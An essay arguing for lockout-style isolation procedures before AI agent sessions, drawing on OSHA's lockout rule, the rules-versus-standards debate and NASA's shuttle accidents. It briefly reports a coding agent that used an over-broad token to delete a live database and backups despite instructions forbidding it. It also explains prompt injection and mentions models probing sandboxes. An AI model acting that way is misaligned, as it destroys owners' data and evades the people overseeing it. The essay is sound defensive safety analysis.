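# Lockout-Style Isolation Procedures for AI Agent Sessions

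## Lockout, agent sessions and the question of fixed rules

Lockout is a safety procedure for people who repair, clean or unjam machines. Before reaching inside, the worker cuts the machine's energy, padlocks the switch in the off position, and tests that the energy is off. The US national rule is *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Workers follow the procedure whether or not anyone thinks the machine is dangerous that day.

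AI agents are AI models that use tools to run code, change files and access online services. An agent's mistake can delete a company's records or send private data to a stranger. The question is whether people who work with agents need a routine like lockout to carry out before every run, however safe the run looks.

### A jammed conveyor

In January 1993, a 25-year-old man at a New Jersey printing company was working the night shift at a baling machine, which presses scrap cardboard into bales. A sloping conveyor belt fed the scraps into a hopper, which jammed before midnight. He climbed the belt, which was switched off, to clear the jam. Workers there usually cleared jams by bracing themselves against the side walls and pushing the cardboard loose with a foot.

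A man fell nearly 14 feet into the hopper of a baling machine, according to NJDOH FACE's *Worker Dies From Multiple Injuries After Fall into Baling Machine*, a report from a state program that investigates deaths at work. His co-worker had left the area and came back to find the machine still off and nobody in sight. The co-worker asked the third man on the shift, and one of them looked through the hopper's window and saw no one. The co-worker assumed the missing man had gone on a break and restarted the machine.

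The co-workers had taken some care by asking and looking. But the power stayed off only as long as everyone nearby believed it should, and the key that controlled the baler was in its lock on the front panel the whole time.

With lockout, a worker doing the same job first turns the key to off and pockets it, which on this baler stops anyone from starting any part of it. To cut the electricity completely, the worker also opens the electrical disconnect, the switch between the machine and its supply, and padlocks it. The worker then presses the start button, and climbs only if nothing moves. A co-worker who comes back ten minutes later cannot start the machine, whatever they conclude about where the worker has gone.

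A lock might not have saved the man, because the medical examiner could not tell whether the fall or the baler killed him, and a lock does not prevent falls. NJDOH FACE separately recommended a platform with guard rails so that nobody would need to stand on the belt. The company had a written lockout policy, but it had trained only its maintenance mechanics in it, and the man clearing the jam was not a mechanic.

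*Hazardous energy* is any type of energy in a quantity that can injure someone. NIOSH's *Preventing Worker Deaths* (1999), an alert from the federal institute for workplace safety research, lists electricity, mechanical motion, pressurized air and extreme temperatures as common sources. *Lockout* means holding the switch or valve in the off position with a physical lock. USPS's *Lockout/tagout*, a safety notice from the US postal service, requires that each device identify its user, that only the person who applied it remove it, and that two people working on one machine each hang their own lock. *Tagout* means hanging a warning tag on the switch. The tag forbids people to use the switch but does not physically stop them.

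The *isolation check* is a test, made before work starts, to confirm that the energy is gone, because a switch in the off position is weak evidence of that. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Lockout/tagout saves lives* warns that equipment can store energy after the power is off, as a baler with a hydraulic ram might. In August 2024, a conveyor belt moved forward while a miner was clearing spillage around its top roller, and the miner fell to his death. *August 11, 2024 Fatality*, an alert from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, advises crews to lock and tag such belts, physically block them against motion, and look for stored energy.

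### A coding agent and a database

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a column for phone numbers to its customer database. The model produces only text. The software around it, the *harness*, sends it the request and descriptions of the available tools, perhaps one that reads files and one that runs database commands. The model returns text that names a tool and gives the exact command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message that the column exists or the harness reaches its step limit.

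A *session* is the whole run, from the request to the final report. It has a particular set of tools, connections and credentials. A *credential* is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach by these means. A company can keep this space small by running the agent in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems.

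If the sandbox holds a practice copy of the customer database and the password for that copy, the worst command the agent can issue ruins only the copy. But someone may have saved the live database's password months ago in a settings file in the same folder, and the sandbox may have a network connection. The agent reads the folder to understand the project. When the practice password fails, it tries the other one, and its command runs on real customers' data. *Pre-Deployment Autonomy Red Lines* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports a similar incident, in which a coding agent found an over-broad token and deleted a startup's live database and its backups in nine seconds.

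Besides editing databases, agents in late 2026 browse the web, coordinate with other agents and work for long stretches, as *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, works across its user's files, email, calendar and online accounts, and agents of its type can install new skills or rewrite their own code. People have trusted such agents with tasks as consequential as stock trades.

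Because of this breadth, an error in one task can surface somewhere else. One permission can include another. *Agent Safety*, a chapter in a guide to AI for water-utility staff, gives the example of a file-editing tool that includes a command for tidying code. That command can use the network, so permission to edit files also gives network access. Credentials also outlast the work. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points out that keys designed for long-lived software stay in memory and logs after a short-lived agent has finished with them. Agents also read text written by strangers. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's working context. Several of the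 agents' protections failed even against attackers of modest ability.

An agent's speed makes these problems worse. Typing speed and the number of systems a person knows how to navigate limit the damage a rogue employee can do, according to an O'Reilly essay, but neither limit applies to an agent.

### What triggers the precaution

A *fixed rule* requires a procedure for a given kind of task, regardless of the estimated risk on that occasion. Under *judgment-based safety*, people choose precautions case by case from an estimate of the current risk. Michigan's workplace safety agency, MIOSHA, includes "clearing jammed mechanisms" in its list of typical tasks that require lockout or tagout. The requirement applies even if the jam looks minor and nobody is likely to touch the switch. USPS describes the assumption that a job is too small for lockout as one of the biggest safety challenges in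 electrical maintenance.

A fixed rule can be strict or lenient, and a careful person using judgment may take heavier precautions than any rule demands. Fixed rules also depend on judgment, since somebody has to decide which tasks they cover. But that person decides in advance, with no jam to clear or shift to finish. At the New Jersey baler, the worker who estimated the risk wanted to get the machine going again and had an innocent explanation for the empty room.

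Both approaches have advocates among people who write about agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets out permissions for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. An agent may read data anywhere without asking. It needs a person's approval to delete anything in a development or test environment, and the system refuses any deletion in the live environment. These permissions depend only on the kind of action and the environment, not on the agent's track record or the operator's confidence.

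*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that static permissions of this sort fit agents poorly. An agent's model, prompt, tools, memory or surroundings may change while it works, so authority that was appropriate at the start of a task can become inappropriate partway through. This is a good objection to relying only on a check at the start, but a weaker one to having the check at all. A system can cut access by rule before the session and withdraw more as the risk rises. The two measures conflict only where a low estimate of risk lets people skip the initial cut, and this is where defenders of fixed rules and defenders of judgment disagree.

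What triggers a precaution is also separate from what enforces it, and a fixed rule can exist only as words. In the deletion that tianpan.co reports, the agent ran a destructive command even though its standing instructions prohibited doing so without approval. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026) describes a programmer's attempt to build a permit gate for coding agents, in which each repair opened a new hole. It compares the result to a height-limit sign at a parking garage, where a steel bar across the entrance would have stopped a truck that was too tall. The sign corresponds closely to tagout and the bar to lockout. An instruction in a prompt is likewise a tag, while withholding a credential or removing a network route is much nearer to a lock.

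### The proposal and its precedents

Before every session, a lockout procedure for agents would require the operator to cut each network connection and withdraw each credential that the task does not need. The operator would do this from outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot undo it, then test the cut by trying, from inside the sandbox, to reach a blocked system and to use a withdrawn credential. The session would start only if those attempts failed. Only named people could restore a connection or a credential. The steps would be the same for a familiar model on a small task as for a new model on a large one.

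Agent isolation differs from factory lockout in one important way. A locked-out baler does no work at all, which is acceptable because the worker wants it to stand still. An agent with every connection cut would be equally safe but of little use for most jobs, so its isolation is nearly always partial, and someone has to decide which connections the task needs. That decision reintroduces judgment at the first step. If operators habitually leave every connection open in case the task needs it, the rest of the procedure protects very little.

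Explicit proposals to apply lockout to agents are hard to find. The one clear case is *Agent Safety*, a guide for treatment operators and utility supervisors. It tells them to copy operating data into a sandbox and let the agent work there, and to treat the live system like an energized 480-volt conductor: "you don't reach into it, you de-energize and tag out first." The guide casts the live plant as the dangerous machine and the agent as the apprentice who must not reach into it, whereas in the proposal above the agent is the machine and its credentials and connections are the hazardous energy.

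The guide also has a nine-item checklist to complete before running an agent. The agent's folder must contain no real credentials, no production system may be reachable, and a reader who cannot tick every box should narrow the task until they can. The checklist is effectively a fixed rule, although it does not require a trial connection to prove the isolation or name one person who alone may lift it. The guide leaves supervision to judgment. The user watches every action on the first task, checks the output after the tenth, and only spot-checks by the hundredth, starting again with each new kind of task. The guide covers a single trade and has no official standing.

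Other writers have proposed similar measures from different starting points. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which concerns agents that operate research instruments, treats the agent as a fallible operator and proposes that every change to an instrument's state, whoever makes it and by whatever route, pass through a common software lock. It also proposes a gateway between the agent and the instruments, with restrictions that no change to the agent's code can lift. Pirch and colleagues draw their analogy from operating systems, which have long had to treat users as untrusted. The Digital Twin Consortium (2026), an industry body, has published ten "laws" for industrial agents, derived from decades of safety-critical engineering.

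According to the security vendor Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*, US agencies and their foreign partners also issued guidance between December 2025 and May 2026 telling operators of critical infrastructure to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly and to grant them the minimum access. This is similar to lockout in that operators take precautions before there is any sign of trouble. Zentera's own list of six controls includes "a tested isolation plan", though having a plan to isolate an agent is weaker than isolating it and testing the isolation before each session.

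Sources that mention both "lockout" and "AI agent" may be about something else. The software company Datagrid, for instance, writes about agents that help factories keep their lockout records in order. The case for lockout in agent sessions therefore rests on analogy rather than on an established standard.

Factory evidence on whether the analogy holds includes death and injury records from before and after the 1989 rule and studies of the *compliance rate*, the share of occasions on which people carry out a required procedure. More evidence comes from comparisons between fixed rules and judgment in other dangerous trades, and from decision theory, which gives reasons to expect one or the other to do better. The evidence about agents themselves is much more recent and consists mainly of incidents and operating rules from 2025 and 2026.

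## What the lockout regulation requires and where it allows judgment

The US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, has been in force since January 1990. Until then OSHA had separate lockout provisions for particular equipment, such as power presses and bakery machines. Some required machines to be lockable but did not require anyone to lock them. Where no provision applied, OSHA had to prove in each contested case that the hazard was recognized and could cause death or serious harm. In 1979 the United Auto Workers (UAW) petitioned for an emergency rule and submitted summaries of 22 members' deaths. OSHA declined to issue an emergency rule and took ten years to finish a permanent one.

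Before anyone services a machine that could injure them by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy, the employer must cut the machine off from its energy sources and disable it. The rule distinguishes *authorized employees*, who lock machines out to service them, from *affected employees*, who operate those machines or work near them.

### From shutdown to restart

OSHA's rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, puts the steps in a fixed order. Suppose a mechanic has to replace a worn part inside a hydraulic press.

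1. Preparation, (d)(1). Before anyone turns the press off, the mechanic must know what kinds of energy it holds, how much of each, what harm they can do and how to control them. Here they are the electricity that drives the pump, the oil under pressure and the weight of the raised upper die.
2. Notice, (c)(9). The mechanic or the employer tells the affected employees, such as the press operator, that locks are about to go on.
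3. Shutdown, (d)(2). Someone stops the press in the normal, orderly way, because an abrupt stop can create hazards of its own.
4. Isolation, (d)(3). The mechanic operates every device that physically blocks energy, which here means opening the electrical disconnect and closing the hydraulic valve. Pressing the stop button does not count. The rule's definition of an energy isolating device excludes push buttons and selector switches, which act only on the machine's control circuit.
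5. Locking, (d)(4). The mechanic fixes a lock to each of those devices so that it stays in the off position.
6. Stored energy, (d)(5). The mechanic bleeds off the oil pressure and lowers or props the die. If pressure could build up again, the mechanic must keep checking until the work is done.
7. Verification, (d)(6). Before touching the part, the mechanic confirms that the energy really is gone. The employer's written procedure has to specify the test, which on many machines means pressing the start button and then returning it to off.
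8. Restoring power, (e). The mechanic checks that the press is intact, that no tools remain inside and that everyone is clear. The locks come off, and the affected employees hear that they are off before anyone starts the machine.

OSHA's accident files show why the sequence continues after the power is off. Two men were repairing a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, ten minutes after its power had gone off. They set a metal bar in a notch to turn the flywheel by hand, but the flywheel was still moving. The bar flew out and killed a colleague who was watching from a ladder. In a government survey of injured workers, two accidents happened on machines that somebody had locked out. In one case the lock was on the wrong power line, and in the other a second line connected to the wiring beyond the lock. A trial start would probably have exposed both mistakes.

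Some jobs need power partway through, for instance to check that a new part lines up. Paragraph (f)(1) requires the mechanic to clear away tools and people, remove the locks, run the test, and then shut down and lock everything again before continuing. The rule has no exception for short tests or nearly finished jobs.

### Who may remove a lock

Under (e)(3), the employee who applied a lock must remove it. If that person has gone home, the employer may have the lock removed, but only under a written procedure that is as safe as removal by the lock's owner and that staff have been trained to follow. The employer must verify that the owner is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and ensure they know the lock is gone before they start work there again. Without the last condition, a mechanic could return in the morning and reach into a machine, believing that yesterday's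 lock still protected them.

If the man at the New Jersey baler had hung his own lock, his co-worker's guess that he was on a break would not have justified removing it. The employer would have had to find out where he was.

When a crew works on a machine together, paragraph (f)(3) requires the group procedure to protect each worker as well as a personal lock would. Commonly, a supervisor locks out the machine and puts the keys in a lockbox. Each worker hangs a personal lock on the box when starting work and removes it when stopping, so the keys stay out of reach until the last worker has finished. One authorized employee has primary responsibility for a set number of workers and must be able to find out who is still exposed. When several crews share the job, another authorized employee coordinates them.

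At a change of shift, (f)(4) requires an orderly transfer of protection from the people leaving to the people arriving. The employer chooses the method, such as having the incoming worker attach a lock before the outgoing worker removes theirs. If outside contractors do the work, (f)(2) requires the two employers to tell each other about their procedures.

### Procedures, training and the yearly inspection

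Under (c)(4), OSHA leaves each employer to write the steps for shutting down its own machines. The procedure must cover how to shut down, isolate and secure the equipment, who places and transfers the locks, how to test the result, and how the employer will enforce the procedure. OSHA reasoned that a simple conveyor with one power source needs far less detail than a long assembly line with many feed points. Two commenters objected that this gave employers too much discretion, while a larger group wanted the flexibility. The rule therefore allows judgment when someone decides what a safe shutdown of a machine involves, but the mechanic who later follows the procedure is not supposed to reopen that decision.

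Training under (c)(7) has three levels. Authorized employees learn to recognize the energy sources and isolate them. Affected employees learn what the procedure is for. Everyone else who may work in the area learns about the procedure and the ban on restarting a locked or tagged machine. An employer must retrain people when their jobs, machines or procedures change in relevant ways, or when it has reason to think they have stopped following the procedure correctly.

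Under (c)(6), an authorized employee who does not use a given procedure must inspect at least once a year how others carry it out. The inspector reviews each authorized employee's responsibilities with them, and the employer certifies the inspection, recording the machine, the date and the names of those involved. This inspection reveals little about everyday behavior, because a mechanic may lock out the same machine dozens of times between inspections and people tend to follow procedures more carefully when an inspector is watching.

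### Locks versus tags

The most disputed issue in the rulemaking was whether a tag could replace a lock. Many commenters told OSHA that only locks were acceptable, because people could carelessly bypass a tag, and passing materials or harsh conditions could damage it or tear it off. An Armco Steel employee testified that the company had given up tags because they did not prevent accidents. Some commenters contended that accidents were more frequent with tags alone than with no safeguard, although others said that nobody had data on accidents with tagged machines.

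One company that relied on tags replied with its own safety record. Its employees had worked more than 488 million hours between January 1980 and September 1988 with 130 lost-time accidents, or about one for every 1,900 years of full-time work. Only one accident had even a marginal connection to tagout, and it involved heat passing through a closed, tagged valve. The company's representative credited good procedures, careful training and accountability, and argued that locks would add nothing. Such a low accident rate suggests a very unusual workplace, and the company also punished every breach of its tag procedures. Its record is good evidence that tags can work under strict management, but weak evidence that they would work in an ordinary factory.

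OSHA accepted that some electric utilities and chemical plants used tags very effectively. It found that these companies all had detailed procedures, extensive training, regular reinforcement and discipline for violations. Discipline seemed to matter most, and it was also the hardest to write into a regulation. A tag works only if it stays attached and everyone who sees it obeys it for as long as the job lasts. OSHA preferred locks because an unauthorized person can remove one only by force, so a lock keeps working when discipline lapses.

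The agency did not think locks were sufficient. A lock on the wrong switch does not isolate the machine, and the UAW cited inadequate procedures in 50 of the 72 member deaths it counted and inadequate training in 49. The rule therefore covers preparation, testing and instruction at length.

In the final text, (c)(2) requires a lock wherever the switch or valve can take one, unless the employer can show that tags would protect workers equally well. To show this, the employer must meet all the rule's requirements for tags and add whatever else is needed to match a lock's protection. In practice, this usually means physically obstructing a restart, for example by removing a valve handle or opening a second disconnect. The employer must also teach workers about the limits of tags, including the "false sense of security" that opponents had warned of.

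If a device cannot take a lock, the employer may use a tag. OSHA defined this exception narrowly, so a valve with no hole for a padlock still counts as lockable if a chain can hold it shut. OSHA estimated that about 90 percent of electrical disconnects could already take a lock. It lacked the cost information to justify making employers convert the remaining equipment at once, so it instead required new machines, and old ones undergoing major repair or modification, to accept locks from January 2, 1990. Tag-only equipment should therefore become less common as old machines wear out.

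### Where the rule stops

The rule excludes several industries, including construction, agriculture, maritime work, and oil and gas drilling. It also excludes the power-generation and transmission installations that electric utilities control. OSHA was preparing separate rules for drilling and utilities. It doubted that the approach would suit construction and agriculture, where workers move from site to site, because lockout details vary between workplaces and temporary workers are hard to train. Commenters who opposed the exclusions replied that the hazard is the same in every industry. Both points are sound, and together they show that a fixed procedure depends heavily on a stable group of people who know the equipment.

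Within the industries it covers, the rule exempts normal production, where machine guards are supposed to protect the operator. Under (a)(2)(ii), lockout applies to servicing during production when a worker must bypass a guard or put any part of the body into a danger zone. In OSHA's table saw example, a worker who adjusts a piece of wood with the guard in place is doing production work, so lockout does not apply. If the wood jams against the blade and the worker has to remove the guard to free it, the job becomes servicing and lockout applies.

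Even then, the rule exempts minor tool changes, adjustments and similar small tasks that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, if the employer protects workers effectively by other means. Applying this exception takes considerable judgment. Clearing jams looks routine and repetitive on a machine that jams twenty times a shift, but frequent jams also expose workers to the danger more often. The employer must also decide whether the alternative protection is effective. For example, a long hook can keep a worker's hands away from the rollers, but OSHA noted that moving parts can strike such a tool and pull it from the worker's grasp.

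Under the simpler exemption for cord-and-plug equipment, a worker who unplugs a bench grinder and keeps the plug under their exclusive control does not need a padlock, because nobody else can restore the power. The exemption holds only where unplugging controls the hazard, so a machine that also contains a compressed spring would need more than unplugging. Another exemption covers *hot taps*, in which workers weld a connection onto a pressurized pipeline. The employer must show that service must continue, that a shutdown is impractical, and that documented procedures and special equipment give workers proven protection.

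An employer may also skip the written procedure for a machine that meets all eight conditions in a note to (c)(4)(i):

- The machine stores no dangerous energy after shutdown.
- It has a single energy source that workers can easily identify and isolate.
- Locking out that source shuts the machine down completely.
- Workers do isolate it and lock it out during servicing.
- One lock is enough.
- The person doing the work has exclusive control of that lock.
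- The work creates no hazard for other employees.
- The employer has had no accidents involving unexpected start-up of the machine while using this exemption.

The exemption removes only the paperwork, so the machine must still be locked out, even after years without an accident. Under the last condition, an accident can end the exemption.

Difficulty does not excuse an employer from the lockout requirement either. OSHA's *Case Study 2*, a training exercise about a robot that lubricates car parts, considers the objection that cutting the power would erase the robot's computer memory. It answers that the employer could have rewired the robot or reloaded the data from another computer. A participant in OSHA's 1988 hearings on the proposed rule had similarly suggested giving the computer a separate power supply so that workers could lock out the moving parts alone.

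### The word "unexpected"

The rule covers servicing in which "unexpected" start-up or a release of stored energy could harm employees, but it does not define "unexpected." OSHA cited General Motors after inspectors at its plants saw workers servicing three machines that were still connected to their power supplies. GM argued that none of these machines could start unexpectedly.

To reach any of them, a worker had to open an electrically interlocked gate, which shut the machine off. Restarting it took eight to twelve steps, during which warning signals or nearby co-workers would have alerted the person inside. An administrative judge threw out the citations. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears employers' challenges, agreed in *Secretary of Labor v. General Motors Corporation, Delco Chassis Division* (1995). The Secretary of Labor, Robert Reich,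 then took the case to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit.

The government did not dispute how the machines worked, but argued that a start-up is "unexpected" whenever it happens before the servicing worker plans for it. Norris (1996), writing for the court in *Reich v. General Motors Corporation*, said that "unexpected" implies surprise, and that a machine that cannot start without giving notice does not surprise anyone. On the government's reading, the rule would cover virtually every machine and "unexpected" would add nothing. The court said the Secretary could amend the rule if he wanted it to be broader.

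This is a persuasive reading of the text, since the drafters repeated the word throughout the rule and italicized it twice. It is more doubtful as a safety principle, because a warning protects only someone who notices it, understands it and can get out in time, while a lock also protects a worker who is deaf, distracted or stuck.

OSHA soon had to turn the ruling into instructions for its inspectors. Miles (1996), in *Enforcement of 29 C.F.R. 1910.147, the Control of Hazardous Energy (LOTO)*, told them not to issue citations in circumstances comparable to GM's. Where an employer relied on warnings instead of locks, the inspector had to evaluate whether the warnings were adequate and reliable. The factors included the time between the signal and the first movement, the time workers needed to reach safety, how easily someone could circumvent the safety features, and whether a mechanical failure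 could defeat them. The inspector also had to consider background noise, the direction the worker was facing, and each worker's hearing and eyesight.

With lockout, nobody has to estimate whether a warning gives a mechanic enough time to get out of a machine. If an alarm sounds 20 seconds before the machine moves and the mechanic normally needs 8 seconds to climb out, the margin is 12 seconds. If the mechanic is wearing ear protection and takes 10 seconds to notice a flashing light, the margin falls to 2 seconds, and freeing a caught sleeve can take that long.

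The ruling brought an estimate of risk back into a rule meant to operate without one. For a machine with start-up warnings, someone must first judge whether workers would escape, and that judgment determines whether lockout is required. The damage to the fixed rule was limited, however. Miles described GM's arrangement as relatively uncommon and expected enforcement in most workplaces to continue as before. An engineer can also examine interlocks and time delays calmly in advance, which is much safer than relying on a tired worker's guess that a room is empty. But whether a worker would escape also depends on their position, hearing and eyesight, which can differ from one job to the next.

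Twenty years later, OSHA tried to solve the problem by deleting the word. Safety News Alert reported that the deletion was one of 18 changes to safety standards that the agency proposed on October 4, 2016. It would have extended the rule to any start-up that could harm a worker, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's article *OSHA's Changes to Lockout/Tagout Rule Facing Major Delay* (2017).

Employers objected. The law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed to airport baggage carousels, whose alarms give clear and timely warning before the belt moves. It also described a small machine whose only switch is placed so that anyone servicing the machine would notice an attempt to restart it. The firm added that thousands of employers and machine makers had relied on the word "unexpected" since 1989. The carousel example is reasonable for an alert adult standing beside the belt, but less reassuring for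 a mechanic lying underneath it.

The proposal stalled after President Trump took office in January 2017. OSHA left the word in place when it issued the final package of changes in May 2019. Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Announces Lockout Tagout and Standards Improvement Project Developments* (2019), a law firm's summary, called this decision perhaps the most significant part of the package. According to SAFTENG's *Proposed Revisions Not Being Finalized*, OSHA said it would consider the issue further as part of a review of the whole standard.

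### Z244.1 and alternative methods

Some industry lawyers wanted to take the GM decision further. They wrote in the National Law Review that they had not advised clients to rely on warnings alone. They thought the better lesson of the case was that a reliable safety circuit can rule out unexpected start-up altogether, so the rule would not apply. This is close to the approach of ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, a voluntary standard on hazardous energy published by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) under American National Standards Institute (ANSI) procedures.

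OSHA based its proposal for the federal rule primarily on the 1982 edition of Z244.1. Later editions of Z244.1 have kept lockout as the default but allow alternative methods after a risk assessment. The employer lists the hazards of a particular task, estimates the likelihood and severity of injury, chooses controls, and documents why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a worker has to enter a robot's enclosure every half hour to straighten a part. Under an alternative method, the worker might open an interlocked gate and take out a key that the robot needs to restart. Two independent circuits would cut power to the robot's motors, and each would monitor the other for faults. Under full lockout, the worker would have to open and padlock the main disconnect, release any stored energy and check that the robot is de-energized, and repeat all of these steps on every visit.

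Supporters of the alternative say that control technology has changed. Lawrence Halprin, a lawyer who has worked on lockout for decades, told 3E, a regulatory news service, that the 1989 rule "was outdated at the time it was adopted". He said OSHA then had only a limited understanding of systems that detect dangerous conditions and automatically put a machine into a safe state. Supporters also cite speed. In the accident survey behind the 1989 rule, lost time was among the most common reasons injured workers gave for leaving a machine on. A slightly weaker protection that workers use every half hour could prevent more injuries than a stronger one they skip.

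The argument against relying on a stop button instead of lockout is that the button only tells a control circuit to hold the machine still, whereas lockout physically breaks the power supply. A fault in the circuit or a command from somebody else can set the machine moving. In one case in OSHA's files, a man was changing the paddles inside an asphalt mixer when a colleague dusting the control room knocked a toggle switch. The mixer's door closed on the man's head and killed him. Modern safety circuits are designed to withstand single faults of this kind, so the old cases do not settle how safe today's equipment is, but they do show what an alternative to lockout has to rule out.

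The risk assessment is another weak point. The employer who carries it out also gains from faster production, and can easily understate the likelihood of harm. An outsider can see at once whether a padlock is on a switch, but checking an assessment means examining circuit designs, failure rates and assumptions about how people behave, much as Miles's inspectors had to do with warning systems. That requires more expertise from everyone involved, and mistakes are harder to spot.

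An employer who follows Z244.1 can still break federal law. In a request for information about control circuits and robotics, OSHA (2019) stated that control-circuit devices are not a compliant way to control hazardous energy during servicing. The employer needs a device that physically isolates the energy, unless the task falls within an exception such as the one for minor servicing.

This may change. OSHA planned to propose a modernized lockout rule by November, under a federal regulatory agenda published on July 3, 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. The proposal would probably allow some computer-based controls. The agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classifies the change as deregulatory. According to the entry, the present rule impedes innovation and updating it may improve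 both safety and efficiency, but the analysis of risks, costs and benefits is still under development.

OSHA had apparently not published the proposal by early December 2026. Even if OSHA publishes it, employers must follow the existing text, including the word "unexpected", until a final rule takes effect.

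## When a fixed rule should beat case-by-case judgment

The argument over the word "unexpected" was largely about whether to decide in advance, as OSHA wanted, or to judge each machine separately, as the court's reading required. Legal scholars call a command that settles the matter in advance a *rule*, and one that leaves it to the individual case a *standard*. Anyone who runs AI agents faces the same choice, which economists have studied for about fifty years.

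### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that a rule usually takes more work to create than a standard because someone has to find out beforehand what people ought to do. A standard takes more work to use, since each person must interpret it before acting and a court must interpret it again afterward. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) gives the example of water pollution, where a rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and a court decides after the release what was hazardous. Kaplow notes that *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) had already made several of the same points.

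Rules therefore suit situations that recur. If an engineer needs 40 hours to work out the right isolation for a common type of agent session, and an operator without a rule spends ten minutes on the question every time, the rule saves time overall after 240 sessions. A company running 50 a day reaches that number within a week. A laboratory that will run an experiment only twice would waste most of those 40 hours by writing a rule.

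Rules also affect behavior. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This advantage of rules may be larger in agent sessions than in law. Courts enforce legal standards, and they have time, evidence and the power to punish a bad guess. An operator told to "use judgment" before a session has a few minutes, and perhaps nobody will ever review the decision.

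Kaplow treats how detailed a decision is as a separate question from when it is made. A rule can draw many distinctions, as OSHA's eight conditions for skipping a written procedure do. Case-by-case judgment can also be crude. A court hearing a minor negligence case does not commission expert studies or weigh every conceivable factor, and an operator with 30 sessions to start in a morning may look at little more than the name of the task.

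People also ignore detailed rules that are too much trouble to learn. Kaplow does not always consider this a failure. If a complicated rule governs the routes for hazardous cargo, most drivers will never read it, but the few who regularly carry such cargo will. This reasoning does not apply well to agents, because someone who uses an agent twice a year can give it the password to a live database as easily as an expert can. A rule for agents therefore has to be short enough for occasional users to learn or built into the software.

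### How repeated success changes the estimate

Judgment depends on an estimate of the danger, and a run of successes can lower that estimate without making anything safer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before two space shuttle accidents that each killed seven people. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. *Columbia* broke up on its return in 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch.

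NASA had known about both problems for years. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that foam may have come off on every mission. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why engineers kept judging the shuttle safe to fly. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the fault. Some damage exceeded the accepted limits, but in circumstances so unusual that they did not expect it to happen again. Other damage occurred so often that they took it as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to see departures from their original expectations as normal.

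The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the loss of *Challenger* were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38 percent chance of 24 successes in a row.

NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but Vaughan found that it would not sacrifice schedule and money to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed able to withstand. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that the launch was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A fixed minimum temperature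 would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch.

The case only partly supports fixed rules. Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken safety rules, but she told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". NASA already had a formal and deliberately adversarial procedure, the Flight Readiness Review, which approved one launch after another. Its senior members relied on the project engineers' analysis, so the extra layers of review added little independent evidence. Because staff had followed every rule, they were also convinced that they had done everything possible for safety.

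NASA's rules fixed the steps of the review but left how much damage was acceptable to judgment, and that limit drifted. A company that required a "risk review" before each agent session could see the same drift. A rule that requires the operator to cut a connection and then confirm, by trying, that the other side can't be reached is much harder to reinterpret.

Repeated success can also make people less likely to follow a fixed rule. A mechanic who has skipped the lock fifty times without harm has much the same evidence as the shuttle engineers had, and the men at the New Jersey baler were used to climbing the belt. But a skipped step can show up in a log, and there is no such record to inspect when someone starts to judge the danger as slightly lower.

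### The broken leg

The best-known objection to mechanical rules comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. Suppose a formula based on a man's habits predicts that he will almost certainly go to the movies on Friday, but a friend knows that he broke his leg that morning. The friend should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. Meehl still generally defended formulas and thought people should rarely overrule them, because most supposed exceptions are far less decisive than a broken leg.

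A fixed isolation rule won't suit every agent session. If an agent is correcting the spelling in a text file, on a computer with no network connection and no credentials, there is nothing to isolate. If a hospital's record system has failed and an agent needs live access to restore it, cutting that access could do more harm than the agent would. The usual isolation may also be too little, for example if an operator has just heard that tonight's model probes its sandbox for weaknesses. A rule can allow for this last case by setting a minimum and letting people add to it. The first two cases need a rule that permits less isolation, which is harder to write safely.

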